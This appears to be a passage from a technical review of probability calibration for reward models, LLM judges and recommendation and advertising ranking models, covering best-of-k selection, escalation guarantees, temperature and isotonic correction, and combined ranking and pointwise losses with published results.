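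Halder and Pehlevan find that drawing more candidates always helps if the judge's favoured value is close enough to the correct one. With a perfect judge, the error of best-of-k eventually falls in proportion to 1/k². If the judge is far off, the error first falls and then rises as k grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the judge scores highly.

Halder and Pehlevan looked for the same pattern in answers to grade-school maths problems by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a small Mistral model as the judge. The error was lowest at an intermediate number of candidates and an intermediate temperature. A more detailed prompt for the judge lowered the best temperature, as the theory predicts for a better judge. When a strong process reward model scored the answers, the error of best-of-k fell almost steadily as k grew. They present these tests as qualitative support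 for the theory.

A misguided judge, unlike a miscalibrated one, puts some answers in the wrong order. Raising T cannot correct that order. It only reduces the influence of the judge's scores, both the mistaken ones and the correct ones.

An experiment by Park and colleagues may show the same danger. In beam search, a process reward model scores partial solutions at every step, and the system keeps the best and extends them. Always using the full budget gave a distilled Llama-8B model an accuracy of 70.2% on MATH500. An adaptive version used 40% of the budget and reached 85.4%. Searching less may have left fewer chances for scoring errors to misdirect the search, but Park and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also did not run beam search with an uncalibrated adaptive rule, so it is unknown how much calibration contributed.

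### Escalating with a guarantee

A developer may want to accept confident answers and escalate the rest, with a guarantee that no more than 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. One way is to count the errors among labelled answers above a proposed confidence threshold, then calculate an upper limit on the true error rate that holds with 95% confidence. The threshold passes if this limit is no higher than 5%. To pass, a threshold needs at least 59 labelled answers above it if none are wrong, and at least 93 if one is.

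The guarantee covers only answers produced in the same way as the labelled ones. Zhuang and colleagues certified thresholds on individual answers, then applied them to the best of 16 answers. The error rate exceeded the 5% target in 44 of 67 combinations of a verifier and a language model. When they instead certified the thresholds on answers selected as the best of 16, the error rate stayed within the target in all 67 combinations.

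Escalation also selects cases, so it can disturb the calibration of the predictions that follow. StartLux's AutoThink models escalate to themselves when their first prediction has a confidence below 90%. The model then writes out its reasoning, predicts again and combines the two predictions, giving the second a weight of 75%. Otherwise it returns the first prediction. The largest version answered 39% of 7,800 test questions directly, and 96% of those answers were right. On the rest, reasoning raised accuracy from 57% to 93%.

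The escalation was clearly useful, but the same confidence can correspond to a different accuracy after it. In 11 of 12 models that Zhuang and colleagues tested, escalated questions had lower accuracy than other questions with the same confidence after reasoning. The first prediction's low confidence still contained information that the second prediction's confidence did not reflect. On some tasks that need a lot of reasoning, the effect was reversed.

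A similar problem appeared when a small model passed its least confident 30% of cases to a larger one. The larger model was overconfident on those cases by 2.3 to 8.4 points, even after ordinary recalibration. Fitting a separate correction for each band of the small model's confidence reduced this overconfidence to 0.6 points or less.

A guarantee on the overall error rate can hide a high error rate among escalated cases. Suppose 90% of accepted answers did not need escalation and 2% of those are wrong, while 27% of the escalated ones are wrong. The overall error rate is then 4.5%, which meets a 5% target. In one test on difficult decisions in Chinese, a StartLux model had an error rate of 27% to 28% on accepted answers that had been escalated. When Zhuang and colleagues required a separate guarantee for these answers, none qualified, so the guarantee held but the hard cases still needed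 another solution.

A well-calibrated model may still be able to accept few of its answers. On questions like those in training, the smallest AutoThink model had a calibration error of 3.7 points, yet with a 5% error target it could accept only 2% of its answers. The two larger models could accept about half. They were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which calibration alone does not measure.

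Low confidence is also not a sufficient reason to escalate. Zhuang and colleagues show that a system should escalate when the expected improvement in its predictions is worth more than the cost. For preferences, the improvement may be zero. If 55% of people prefer answer A, a prediction of 55% is already correct, and a stronger judge can't improve it. A human reviewer would only add one more opinion. The accept-or-review rule assumes that a review finds the right answer, but such a pair may not have one.

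### Choosing which comparisons to ask about

The difference between a divided public and an uncertain model also matters when a developer can afford only a limited number of human comparisons. Asking about the pairs with predictions closest to 50% would waste many questions on pairs where people simply disagree.

Zhou and Biyik use a rule that separates the two. They draw several plausible reward models that all fit the answers collected so far, and look for pairs on which these models disagree. The value of a comparison is its information gain:

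information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

H measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 for a prediction of 0% or 100% to 1 for a prediction of 50%. If every plausible model predicts 50%, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0, because another vote would not help distinguish the models. If half of them predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

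The rule uses the size of the probabilities, so multiplying all the scores by the same factor can change which question it chooses. In each pair below, half of the plausible models make the first prediction and half the second.

| Pair | Predictions | Information gain | Predictions with all score gaps doubled | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% and 40% | 0.03 | 69% and 31% | 0.11 |
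| 2 | 95% and 75% | 0.06 | 99.7% and 90% | 0.04 |

With the original scores, the developer should ask about pair 2. The overconfident models make pair 1 look more valuable to ask about, although every model still ranks the same answer higher in each pair.

Drawing many plausible versions of a large neural network takes a lot of computation. Zhou and Biyik reduce it by letting the network's parameters vary along only a few directions. After each human answer, a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating uncertain estimates, revises the range of plausible values. In simulated control tasks, their method needed no more comparisons than four established alternatives to learn preferences, and it ran faster. The methods differ in more than calibration, though, and none of the tests involved language models. The tests therefore don't measure how many human comparisons a miscalibrated reward model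 would waste in RLHF.

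## Can the probabilities be corrected after training?

A developer can often remove most of a preference model's average calibration error without retraining the model, by fitting a simple curve that converts its probabilities into more accurate ones. This works as long as the model makes the same kind of error everywhere and new comparisons resemble those used for the fit. The curve adds no information about which answer people prefer.

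### Fitting and testing a correction

The developer collects human comparisons that the model did not train on, fits the correction to some of them and measures calibration on the rest. *Probability calibration*, in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, also calls for data that the model has not seen. Training pairs would give the wrong correction, because if the model orders all of them correctly, the best fit makes it even more confident.

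*From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) follows this procedure with reward models. It fits a correction for each model on 11,026 pairs and tests it on 11,535 pairs with different prompts.

If the preferred answer comes first in every pair, a flexible correction learns that the first answer wins 100% of the time. Including each pair in both orders prevents this. Temperature scaling gives the same result whether the data includes one order or both.

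### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every score gap by one fitted number, T:

corrected P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B) / T))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap equals the log-odds of the prediction, log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose people choose the favoured answer in only 75% of the pairs that a model predicts at 90%. The log-odds are 2.197 for 90% and 1.099 for 75%, so dividing the score gap by T = 2.197 / 1.099 = 2 corrects the prediction. Dividing by the same T lowers a prediction of 99% to 91%, as its log-odds fall from 4.595 to 2.298, and lowers a prediction of 60% to 55%.

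Correcting the predictions to 91% and 55% assumes that the model overstates all its gaps by the same factor. If people choose the favoured answer in 60% of the pairs predicted at 60%, the correction makes those predictions underconfident. In practice, developers choose the T that gives the lowest average penalty over all the held-out pairs. The usual penalty is the one from reward-model training, though Qiao and colleagues use the Brier score.

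Estimating T takes little data because it is a single number. With 50 pairs predicted at 90% and a true rate of 75%, chance typically moves the observed frequency between 69% and 81%, which puts T between 1.5 and 2.8. Even T = 1.5 lowers the prediction to 81%, much closer to the true rate than the original 90%. With 1,000 such pairs, T typically falls between 1.9 and 2.1.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that temperature scaling was often the most effective correction for image and document classifiers. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports near-perfect calibration with a temperature of 1.75 for a model that predicts whether an answer is correct, though the model's probabilities were already reasonably good before scaling.

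Temperature scaling leaves a prediction of 50% unchanged, so it cannot remove a constant bias towards one side. It also fails when the predictions' log-odds aren't all wrong by the same factor. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) found this with models that predict which telephone customers will leave. The models' training gave extra weight to the rarer outcome, which pushed the predictions into two clusters that no single temperature could correct.

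### More flexible curves

Platt scaling adds a second number, a constant b:

corrected P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × gap + b)))

With b = 0, this is temperature scaling with T = 1/a. The constant b is useful for an LLM judge that favours whichever answer it reads first. In the earlier example, a judge gave the same summary 85% in first place and 55% in second. Subtracting 0.77 from the log-odds of whichever summary comes first gives that summary about 72% in both orders, with only one call to the judge. This correction can also change the verdict, since a 60% preference for the first summary becomes 41%. It works only if the bias is about the same size for every pair. For a reward model that scores each answer separately, b should be zero, because equal scores should mean 50% in either order.

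In the customer study, Platt scaling halved the ECE of the worst-calibrated models but slightly worsened models that were already well calibrated.

Histogram binning makes no assumption about the shape of the error. It sorts the predictions into bins and replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing curve with the smallest squared error. If a group with higher predictions has a lower observed frequency than the group below it, it merges the two groups and gives both their combined frequency. The table applies three corrections to four groups of 100 pairs.

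| Average prediction | Favoured answer won | Temperature scaling (T = 2.4) | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 58 of 100 | 56% | 58% | 58% |
| 75% | 66 of 100 | 61% | 66% | 64% |
| 85% | 62 of 100 | 67% | 62% | 64% |
| 95% | 78 of 100 | 77% | 78% | 78% |

Histogram binning reverses the order of the second and third groups, although a difference of four wins could easily be due to chance. It needs about 100 pairs per bin just to reduce the typical error to four or five percentage points, so ten bins require about 1,000 pairs.

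Isotonic regression never reverses the order of predictions, but it creates ties. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that isotonic regression can correct any increasing distortion but overfits more easily than Platt scaling. A copy of scikit-learn's documentation on GitVerse advises against using it with far fewer than 1,000 examples. The ends of the curve are especially unreliable. If the favoured answer won each of the five most confident comparisons, the curve assigns 100% to every prediction in that range.

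Isotonic regression's flexibility can be worthwhile when there is enough data. It was the best correction for four of the five customer models. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used it on three LLM judges that graded medical diagnoses more strictly than doctors did. With 330 expert scores, the correction brought the judges into closer agreement. It also narrowed the range of their grades, because it raised all of them while the maximum remained 5.

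These curves have another drawback for training language models. RLHF needs one score per answer, but the curves correct the probability for a pair. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and a fitted curve turns a gap of 1 into log-odds of 0.8 and a gap of 2 into log-odds of 1.0. A should then score 0.8 more than B, and B 0.8 more than C, which puts A 1.6 above C, but the curve puts A only 1.0 above C. If every size of gap can occur, only dividing all gaps by the same number avoids such contradictions. Temperature scaling does this, but in RLHF it has the same effect as changing beta. Other curves can still be used when every answer is compared with one fixed reference, as in Preference as Reward (PAR).

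### One temperature for an LLM judge

Fathullah and Gales tested temperature scaling on their Flan-T5 judge, with a separate temperature for each of the four qualities in SummEval. It removed nearly all of the ECE:

| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order, original | 0.098 | 0.038 | 0.099 | 0.119 |
| One order, temperature scaling | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
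| Average of both orders, original | 0.028 | 0.018 | 0.048 | 0.062 |
| Average of both orders, temperature scaling | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

They chose the temperatures by minimising the ECE on SummEval, the same dataset used for these results. Fitting one number to thousands of comparisons leaves little room for overfitting, but the test does not show whether the same temperatures would work on other texts.

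The second row also doesn't show a remaining error. Temperature scaling doesn't remove the judge's preference for one position, so the judge can still change its verdict when the summaries swap places. The ECE can still be near zero, because errors cancel out when the probabilities are too high in one order and too low in the other.

Temperature scaling changed no verdicts, since a probability above 50% stays above 50%. Fathullah and Gales also show that it divides the Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the judge's probabilities by the temperature T, which keeps their order. They conclude that it does not affect the ranking of the summaries.

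The proof treats each comparison separately, so it is exact only if one set of scores can match all the judge's probabilities. Real judges are less consistent, so temperature scaling can change the ranking. Suppose a judge compares four summaries and rates A and B equal. It gives A a 95% chance against C and 55% against D, and gives B a 76% chance against both C and D. When every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks summaries by their total expected wins. Not counting their tie, B is ahead of A by 1.52 expected wins to 1.50. After temperature scaling with T = 2, A is ahead by 1.34 to 1.28.

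Temperature scaling is therefore unlikely to help much if a developer only wants a ranking. Choosing better comparisons helped Fathullah and Gales much more. In the coherence rankings, an earlier selection rule needed about 83 of the 240 possible comparisons per article to reach 90% of the full set's rank correlation with human ratings. A rule that selects pairs likely to be in the wrong order needed about 28.

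Temperature scaling is more useful for deciding which verdicts to trust, but it is limited there too. As Fathullah and Gales discarded more of the least confident comparisons, accuracy on the rest rose at first, then fell when only the most confident remained. Changing the temperature cannot fix this, because the same comparisons remain the most confident. Fathullah and Gales suggest averaging several judges or several prompts, but did not test either.

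### Recommendations and items nobody saw

Recommender systems have a harder version of the problem, because they need the probability that a user will like a single item. Many are trained only to score items a user chose above items the user did not choose, so their scores have no natural zero. Kweon, Kang and Yu (2022), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities with Personalized Ranking Models*, proposed two corrections for such scores:

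Gaussian calibration: P(like) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s² + b × s + c)))

Gamma calibration: P(like) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × log s + b × s + c)))

Here s is the item's score, and for Gamma calibration the developer first shifts all scores above zero. The Gaussian formula follows from Bayes' rule if the scores of liked and disliked items each follow a normal distribution. If both distributions are equally wide, a = 0 and the formula reduces to Platt scaling. But users like only about one item in ten, and the scores of the other items tend to vary more. Gamma calibration allows for skewed distributions.

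Both formulas need a constraint to keep items in the same order. Suppose liked items have an average score of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and disliked items have an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The Gaussian formula then gives a = −0.375 and b = 2, and the probability falls as the score rises above 2.67, because disliked items, whose scores vary more, make up a growing share of the highest scores. Kweon and colleagues restrict a and b so that the probability rises over the whole range of scores.

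Kweon and colleagues also correct for missing data. A user who never played a song may dislike it or may never have come across it. Suppose 20 of 100 users saw a song, and half of those liked and played it. The data contain 10 plays, so an ordinary fit would estimate a 10% probability of liking the song. Kweon and colleagues instead divide each play by the chance that the user saw the song, here 0.2. Each of the 10 plays then counts as five likes and minus four dislikes, while the other 90 users count as one dislike each. The totals are 50 likes and 90 − 40 = 50 dislikes, which gives the correct probability of 50%.

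The chance that a user saw an item is usually unknown. Kweon and colleagues estimate it by dividing the item's number of interactions by that of the most popular item and taking the square root. They set a minimum of 0.1 so that items with few interactions don't get very large weights. This is a rough guess, since an item can be unpopular because people saw it and disliked it.

The tests of these corrections used ratings of randomly chosen songs and coats, so that exposure did not distort the results. The table gives the ECE of three recommendation models on the songs.

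| Correction | BPR | CML | LightGCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (sigmoid of the score) | 0.3065 | 0.0526 | 0.3024 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0146 | 0.0635 | 0.0154 |
| Platt scaling, unweighted | 0.0126 | 0.0515 | 0.0099 |
| Platt scaling, weighted for exposure | 0.0106 | 0.0303 | 0.0070 |
| Gaussian calibration, weighted | 0.0106 | 0.0285 | 0.0061 |
| Gamma calibration, weighted | 0.0100 | 0.0287 | 0.0065 |

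Fitting almost any curve removed most of the error for BPR and LightGCN, while the improvement for CML came mainly from the weighting. The new formulas added little to weighted Platt scaling. The low ECE values are also partly due to how few songs users liked, since predicting the overall average for every song would produce a low ECE too.

### One curve for different prompts

A correction based only on the model's confidence treats all predictions of 80% alike. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) looked for groups of questions on which language models err in opposite directions. They tested 12 models without chat training on four datasets, including Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless comparisons.

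For each training example, the method calculates the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. It then trains a small network to place examples with similar errors near each other. The average error of an example's neighbours shows whether its own prediction is probably too high or too low. If the model predicts 70% and outcomes for similar examples were on average 10 points lower than predicted, the simplest correction is to 60%. The method adjusts the size of this correction and keeps the result between 0% and 100%.

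With the language model Qwen3-8B, the preference predictions looked only moderately miscalibrated overall, but they were much too high for some groups of examples and much too low for others. Dividing the data into helpfulness and harmlessness did not reveal these groups. Of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, 18 had a group whose calibration error exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. The worst group contained 41% of the test examples on average.

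Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration overall but often worsened predictions that were already accurate. The local correction reduced the error in both kinds of miscalibrated group without worsening the accurate predictions. The comparison somewhat favours the local correction because the same method defined the groups. "Too high" here refers to the probability of the first answer, so position bias may explain part of the pattern. The study does not cover reward models.

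A simpler option is to use a separate temperature for each kind of prompt, if the developer knows the kinds in advance and can label enough comparisons for each. Park and colleagues found the same problem in process reward models and replaced the single curve with quantile regression. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) makes the correction during training by adjusting the calibration parameters and the language model together, but it corrects the language model's own confidence, not predictions of human preferences.

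### Corrections that go out of date

All these methods assume that future comparisons resemble the held-out ones. RLHF breaks this assumption because it is meant to change the language model's answers. Suppose that at the start of training, people choose the higher-scoring answer in 75% of pairs with a score gap of 2.197, so the developer sets T = 2. Later, the language model learns to exploit the reward model, and people choose the higher-scoring answer in only 60% of pairs with that gap. The corrected prediction is still 75%, and matching the new rate would require a temperature of about 5.4.

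Roitman (2026) warns of this drift in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a practical guide to fast decision models. He recommends refitting the temperature on 50 to 200 fresh labels and cites other researchers' work in which 50 labels restored most of the calibration. It is plausible that 50 labels are enough to fit a single temperature, but he gives no measurements from RLHF. Repeated refitting would also require people to keep judging new answers during training.

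### Wrong orders stay wrong

If a reward model gives the worse answer the higher score, an order-preserving correction can only make the mistake less confident. Changing the order requires information that the score does not contain. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) uses answer length as well as an LLM judge's score to estimate the labels it treats as correct. Two answers with the same score can then get different estimates. Including length made the ranking more accurate because the judges had favoured long answers.

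Adding judges can also provide more information. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues for keeping weak judges in a panel if labelled comparisons are available. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the developer can reverse its verdicts. Li proves that extra judges cannot worsen the best possible calibrated prediction, but the proof assumes that their accuracy is known. In practice, the developer has to estimate each added judge's accuracy from limited labels.

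Li's experiments on four benchmarks favour the full panel, but the results look too good. A log penalty of 0.006 on RewardBench 2 means the correct answer typically received a probability of 99.4%. The mathematical argument is therefore stronger evidence than the measured gains.

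## What have search and advertising systems shown?

Search and advertising companies have tested calibrated ranking models on millions of live users, and several report more clicks or revenue. But the tests usually also changed the order of the items, so the gains can't be credited to calibration alone. There is stronger evidence that companies can train a single model to both rank items well and give usable probabilities.

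### How a click rate enters an auction

Advertisers often bid an amount per click, so an advertisement that nobody clicks earns the platform nothing. The platform therefore ranks advertisements by expected value, the bid multiplied by the predicted click rate. Suppose two advertisements compete for one place:

| Advertisement | Bid per click | Predicted click rate | Predicted value | True click rate | True value |
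|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5% | 0.10 | 3% | 0.06 |
| B | 1 | 8% | 0.08 | 8% | 0.08 |

A wins although B is worth more, so the platform loses a quarter of the expected value it could have had. As with the threshold rule for reviewing verdicts, the error matters only because it puts the prediction on the wrong side of a threshold, which here is 4%, the click rate above which A would be worth more than B. A prediction of 3.5% would also have been too high, but B would still have won.

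The prediction affects the price too. Under a common auction rule, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, which for A is 0.08 / 0.05 = 1.60 per click. At A's true click rate, 100 displays bring in 4.80. With accurate predictions, B would have won at a price of 0.06 / 0.08 = 0.75 per click, and 100 displays would have brought in 6.00.

Shifting or stretching scores has different effects here than in comparisons of two answers, where a shift cancels out. Suppose advertisements A and B have true click rates of 5% and 8%, and A should win because its higher bid gives it the higher expected value. Adding 0.69 to both scores doubles the predicted odds of a click and raises the predicted rates to 9.5% and 14.8%. A still wins, because a shift multiplies small click rates by nearly the same factor. But if the platform shows only advertisements above a fixed expected value, such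 as 0.12, the shift makes both wrongly qualify.

Doubling the scores instead lowers the predictions to 0.28% and 0.75%. B then wins the auction, and the expected value falls by a fifth. The model ranks B as more likely to be clicked both before and after the doubling, so the order of its scores doesn't reveal the mistake.

### Why ranking losses leave the level open

The simplest way to train a click model is with a pointwise loss, which treats each item separately. The penalty is −log p if the user clicked and −log(1 − p) if not, where p is the predicted click rate. This pushes each prediction toward the actual click frequency. Ranking losses compare items shown together and often produce a better order.

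Two common ranking losses use formulas familiar from reward models. The pairwise loss is the Bradley–Terry penalty for a clicked item against an unclicked one. The listwise loss, also called the softmax loss, applies the same penalty to the clicked item's top-1 probability. If a user clicked A and not B or C, it is:

listwise loss = −log(exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B) + exp(s_C)))

Adding a constant w to every score changes neither the pairwise nor the listwise loss. In the pairwise loss, w cancels in the difference between two scores. In the listwise loss, adding w multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(w), which also cancels.

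With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the listwise loss is 0.41. Adding 100 to each score leaves this loss unchanged, although the scores now imply that a click on each item is almost certain. The pointwise loss, summed over the three items, would rise from 2.13 to 201. The added constant can also differ from one search to the next, as it can between prompts.

Yan, Qin and colleagues (2022) point out a further danger in *Scale Calibration of Deep Ranking Models*. Because the loss doesn't penalise a shift in all the scores, small changes in the average score can accumulate as training continues. They state that the scores must eventually diverge to infinity, but their proof shows only that nothing in the loss prevents this. In their experiment on Istella, a public set of search results, the average score drifted steadily with three ranking losses. With the listwise loss, the drift was on the order of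 a thousand.

Very large scores can also damage the ranking. Near 1,000,000, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.06 apart, so smaller differences between items' scores disappear.

Yan and colleagues saw both problems on data from Google's search advertisements, where companies retrain models continuously on new clicks. After training on five months of data, a model that used only the listwise loss predicted an average click rate 99.6% below that of the existing pointwise model. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a clicked advertisement above an unclicked one, was 1.8% lower. Platt scaling restored the average click rate but couldn't restore the AUC.

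### Adding a pointwise loss

The oldest remedy is to train on both losses at once:

total loss = α × ranking loss + (1 − α) × pointwise loss

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between order and scale. The ranking loss improves the order, and the pointwise loss stops the scores from drifting. Sculley (2010), in *Combined Regression and Ranking*, reported that training with both losses often matched whichever single-loss method did better on each kind of measure, including in predicting ad clicks.

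Yan and colleagues tested this combination on the Google data, changing only the loss. The average predicted click rate matched the pointwise model's, and AUC was 0.9% higher. They consider even a 0.5% gain very significant for the business. Google deployed the method, and they report consistent gains with live users but give no figures. Because the ranking improved while the average prediction stayed the same, the comparison doesn't measure what better calibration is worth. An unchanged average is also a weak test of calibration, since predictions that are too high and too low can cancel out.

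Yan and colleagues also tried a version with two outputs. One output, trained with the pointwise loss, supplies the predictions. They used the other, trained with the ranking loss, only to shape the layers that the two outputs share. Across the weights they tested, this version stayed close to the pointwise model's calibration, while the simple combination varied widely between good ordering and good calibration.

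### A reference item with a fixed score

Their third method builds the zero point into the ranking loss itself. The calibrated softmax adds an imaginary item to every list, with a score fixed at 0 and a label y₀ chosen by the developer. For each real item i with label y_i, the loss becomes:

loss = −Σ y_i × s_i + (y₀ + Σ y_i) × log(1 + Σ exp(s_i))

The 1 inside the logarithm is exp(0), the strength of the imaginary item. Because its score cannot move, shifting all the real scores changes the loss. At the minimum, each item's share of the total strength equals its share of the total expected label:

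exp(s_i) / (1 + Σ exp(s_j)) = E[y_i] / (y₀ + Σ E[y_j])

The imaginary item's share is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(s_j)) = y₀ / (y₀ + Σ E[y_j]). Dividing the equation for item i's share by this one gives E[y_i] = y₀ × exp(s_i). With y₀ = 0.1, a score of −0.69 means a click rate of 5%, and a score of −0.22 means 8%. However, the formula has no upper limit, so a score above 2.3 would imply a click rate above 100%.

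The table shows results on two public search datasets, Web30K and Istella, where the models predicted whether a document was relevant. NDCG@10 measures the quality of the first ten results, giving more weight to those ranked higher. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | Web30K: NDCG@10 | ECE | Istella: NDCG@10 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise loss | 0.457 | 0.114 | 0.638 | 0.018 |
| Listwise loss | 0.500 | 0.543 | 0.698 | 0.596 |
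| Listwise loss, then Platt scaling | 0.500 | 0.149 | 0.698 | 0.024 |
| Both losses | 0.497 | 0.126 | 0.686 | 0.021 |
| Two outputs | 0.495 | 0.127 | 0.662 | 0.023 |
| Calibrated softmax | 0.501 | 0.160 | 0.698 | 0.023 |

The calibrated softmax kept the order of the ordinary listwise loss and removed most of the calibration error. Its calibration did not match the pointwise model's on either dataset in the table, although Yan and colleagues describe the two as equal. On Web30K, its calibration was also worse than that of Platt scaling applied after training. Its main advantage is that its scores don't drift, which matters for a model that is trained continuously. Yan and colleagues did not test it on the Google advertisements.

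The ECE values for Web30K overstate the models' miscalibration. Yan and colleagues sorted each query's documents into ten bins of about 12 documents each. With so few documents per bin, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.10 by chance, so the pointwise model's 0.114 leaves little room for improvement.

### Two losses that want different scores

*Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (Bai, Jagerman and colleagues, 2022) describes a conflict that arises when a pointwise loss is simply combined with a listwise loss. If an item has a true click rate P, the pointwise loss pushes its score towards log(P / (1 − P)), while the listwise loss pushes it towards log P plus a constant.

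For items with click rates of 50% and 20%, the pointwise loss is lowest when the scores differ by 1.39, and the listwise loss is lowest when they differ by 0.92, so no pair of scores minimizes both. For click rates of 8% and 5%, these gaps are 0.50 and 0.47, so the conflict nearly disappears when clicks are rare.

Bai, Jagerman and colleagues resolve it by using predicted click rates in the listwise loss in place of exponentiated scores. If the user clicked A, the new listwise loss is:

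loss = −log(p_A / (p_A + p_B + p_C))

where each p is the click rate implied by the item's score. They add this to the pointwise loss with a weight, as before. In the two-item example, accurate predictions give the first item 0.50 / 0.70 = 71% of the total. That is also its share of the expected clicks, so the listwise loss no longer pulls the scores away from the correct click rates.

The proof has a small gap because it treats the total number of clicks as fixed. The listwise loss divides each click by that total, which varies when users can click several items. If users click the two items independently, the listwise loss is actually lowest at a share of 75%. The two losses are identical when users click at most one item per list, and nearly identical when clicks are rare.

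On three public datasets (Web30K, Istella and one from Yahoo), the new loss ranked results better and had a lower ECE than the simple combination. On the Yahoo dataset, NDCG@10 rose from 0.701 to 0.705 and ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.155.

The team then tested it on YouTube Search. Both combinations ranked results better on logged data than the existing pointwise model, but the simple one made click predictions worse. Its area under the precision–recall curve, a measure of how well a model picks out the clicked items, fell by 0.37%. With the new loss, that area rose by 0.22%, although the pointwise penalty was still 0.03% higher than the existing model's.

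In a live test on millions of users, the new model raised the percentage of clicks from search by 0.66% and reduced abandoned searches, where the user neither clicks nor tries another query, by 0.31%. YouTube deployed the model. It ranked results better than before and predicted click rates about as accurately, so the test supports improving ranking without much loss of calibration. The simple combination never reached live users because its click predictions were worse, so nobody measured how much harm those predictions would have done.

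### Separate scores for clicking and not clicking

Sheng, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Optimization of Ranking and Calibration with Contextualized Hybrid Model*, avoid the conflict by giving each item two scores. Their method for Alibaba's advertisements, called JRC, has a score c for clicking and a score n for not clicking, and predicts:

P(click) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c − n)))

The training loss has two parts. The first is the usual pointwise penalty on this probability. The second compares the advertisements a user saw in the same session, a period of about ten minutes. For a clicked advertisement, this second penalty is −log of its share of the session's total exp(c), and for an unclicked one, it is −log of its share of the total exp(n).

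The ranking part pushes c towards log P plus a constant and n towards log(1 − P) plus another constant. The difference c − n is then log(P / (1 − P)) plus a constant. This already has the gaps between items that the pointwise loss requires, so the pointwise loss only has to set the constant. In the earlier example with click rates of 50% and 20%, the gap is 0.92 for c and −0.47 for n, and 0.92 − (−0.47) gives the required 1.39. JRC can also learn from sessions without any clicks, which contribute nothing to an ordinary listwise loss.

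Sheng and colleagues trained several models on 1.8 billion advertisement displays from one day and tested them on a sample from the next day. GAUC is the AUC calculated separately for each user and then averaged.

| Loss | GAUC | Predicted clicks divided by actual clicks | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 0.6642 | 1.12 | 0.0021 |
| Pairwise only | 0.6710 | 25.0 | 0.4517 |
| Listwise only | 0.6714 | 27.2 | 0.4884 |
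| Pointwise and pairwise | 0.6673 | 1.13 | 0.0024 |
| JRC | 0.6705 | 1.10 | 0.0018 |

JRC kept most of the ranking improvement from the pure ranking losses and had the best calibration. Clicks are rare (the figures imply that users clicked on about 1.9% of the advertisements), so its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0018 is nearly a tenth of the click rate. This is consistent with the 10% excess in predicted clicks. On the public Avazu advertising dataset, however, JRC's ECE was 0.0065, worse than the pointwise model's 0.0042.

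JRC performed worse when it compared all the items in a training batch instead of those in one session. Its ranking score (GAUC) fell to 0.6654 and its calibration error (ECE) rose to 0.0029. This was predictable, because an advertisement shown to one user provides little information about another user's choices.

In a live test on Alibaba's display advertising platform, JRC increased the click-through rate by 4.4% and revenue per thousand displays by 2.4%. These are the largest gains reported for any of these losses, but JRC improved both ranking and calibration. Testing it against a model with the same ranking but worse calibration would have shown how much of the gain came from calibration.

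Grouping a session's items in one training batch is difficult when data arrive as a stream across many machines. *A Self-boosted Framework for Calibrated Ranking* (2024), from the video platform Kuaishou, removes the need to group them. The system stores the deployed model's scores for the whole list and attaches them to every item as extra inputs. The ranking loss can then compare an item's score with its competitors' stored scores, even if those competitors are in other batches. A separate calibration module keeps the pointwise and ranking losses from acting on the same output. Because the method relies on the deployed model's scores to represent an item's competitors, errors in those scores can affect the new model's training.

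### Kuaishou's flexible calibration curve

A later project at Kuaishou, which included four of the researchers behind the self-boosted framework, left the ranking model unchanged and corrected its predictions afterwards. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems*, use a neural network that outputs the slope of a calibration curve. The slope is always positive, so adding it up from zero to the original score gives a curve that never falls. The network also receives the item's features, which let it use a different curve for each kind of item:

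corrected P = sigmoid(exp(w(x)) × U(s, x) + b(x))

Here s is the original prediction, x stands for the features, U is the height of the curve, and w and b are further adjustments that depend on the features. Two items can swap places only if their features differ.

Training combines the pointwise loss with a second term that directly penalizes miscalibration. Like the ECE, this term sorts predictions into bins, but it squares the gap between the average prediction and the observed rate in each bin. Some bins get few items from a single training batch, so the method carries running averages from one batch to the next.

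The researchers tested the network on Avazu and compared it with the calibration module from the self-boosted framework. The last column shows the average relative error within categories such as website or device type.

| Correction | AUC | ECE | Error within categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7413 | 0.0413 | 0.348 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.7413 | 0.0088 | 0.166 |
| Self-boosted module | 0.7516 | 0.0051 | 0.099 |
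| Monotonic network without item features | 0.7413 | 0.0080 | 0.147 |
| Monotonic network | 0.7521 | 0.0033 | 0.084 |

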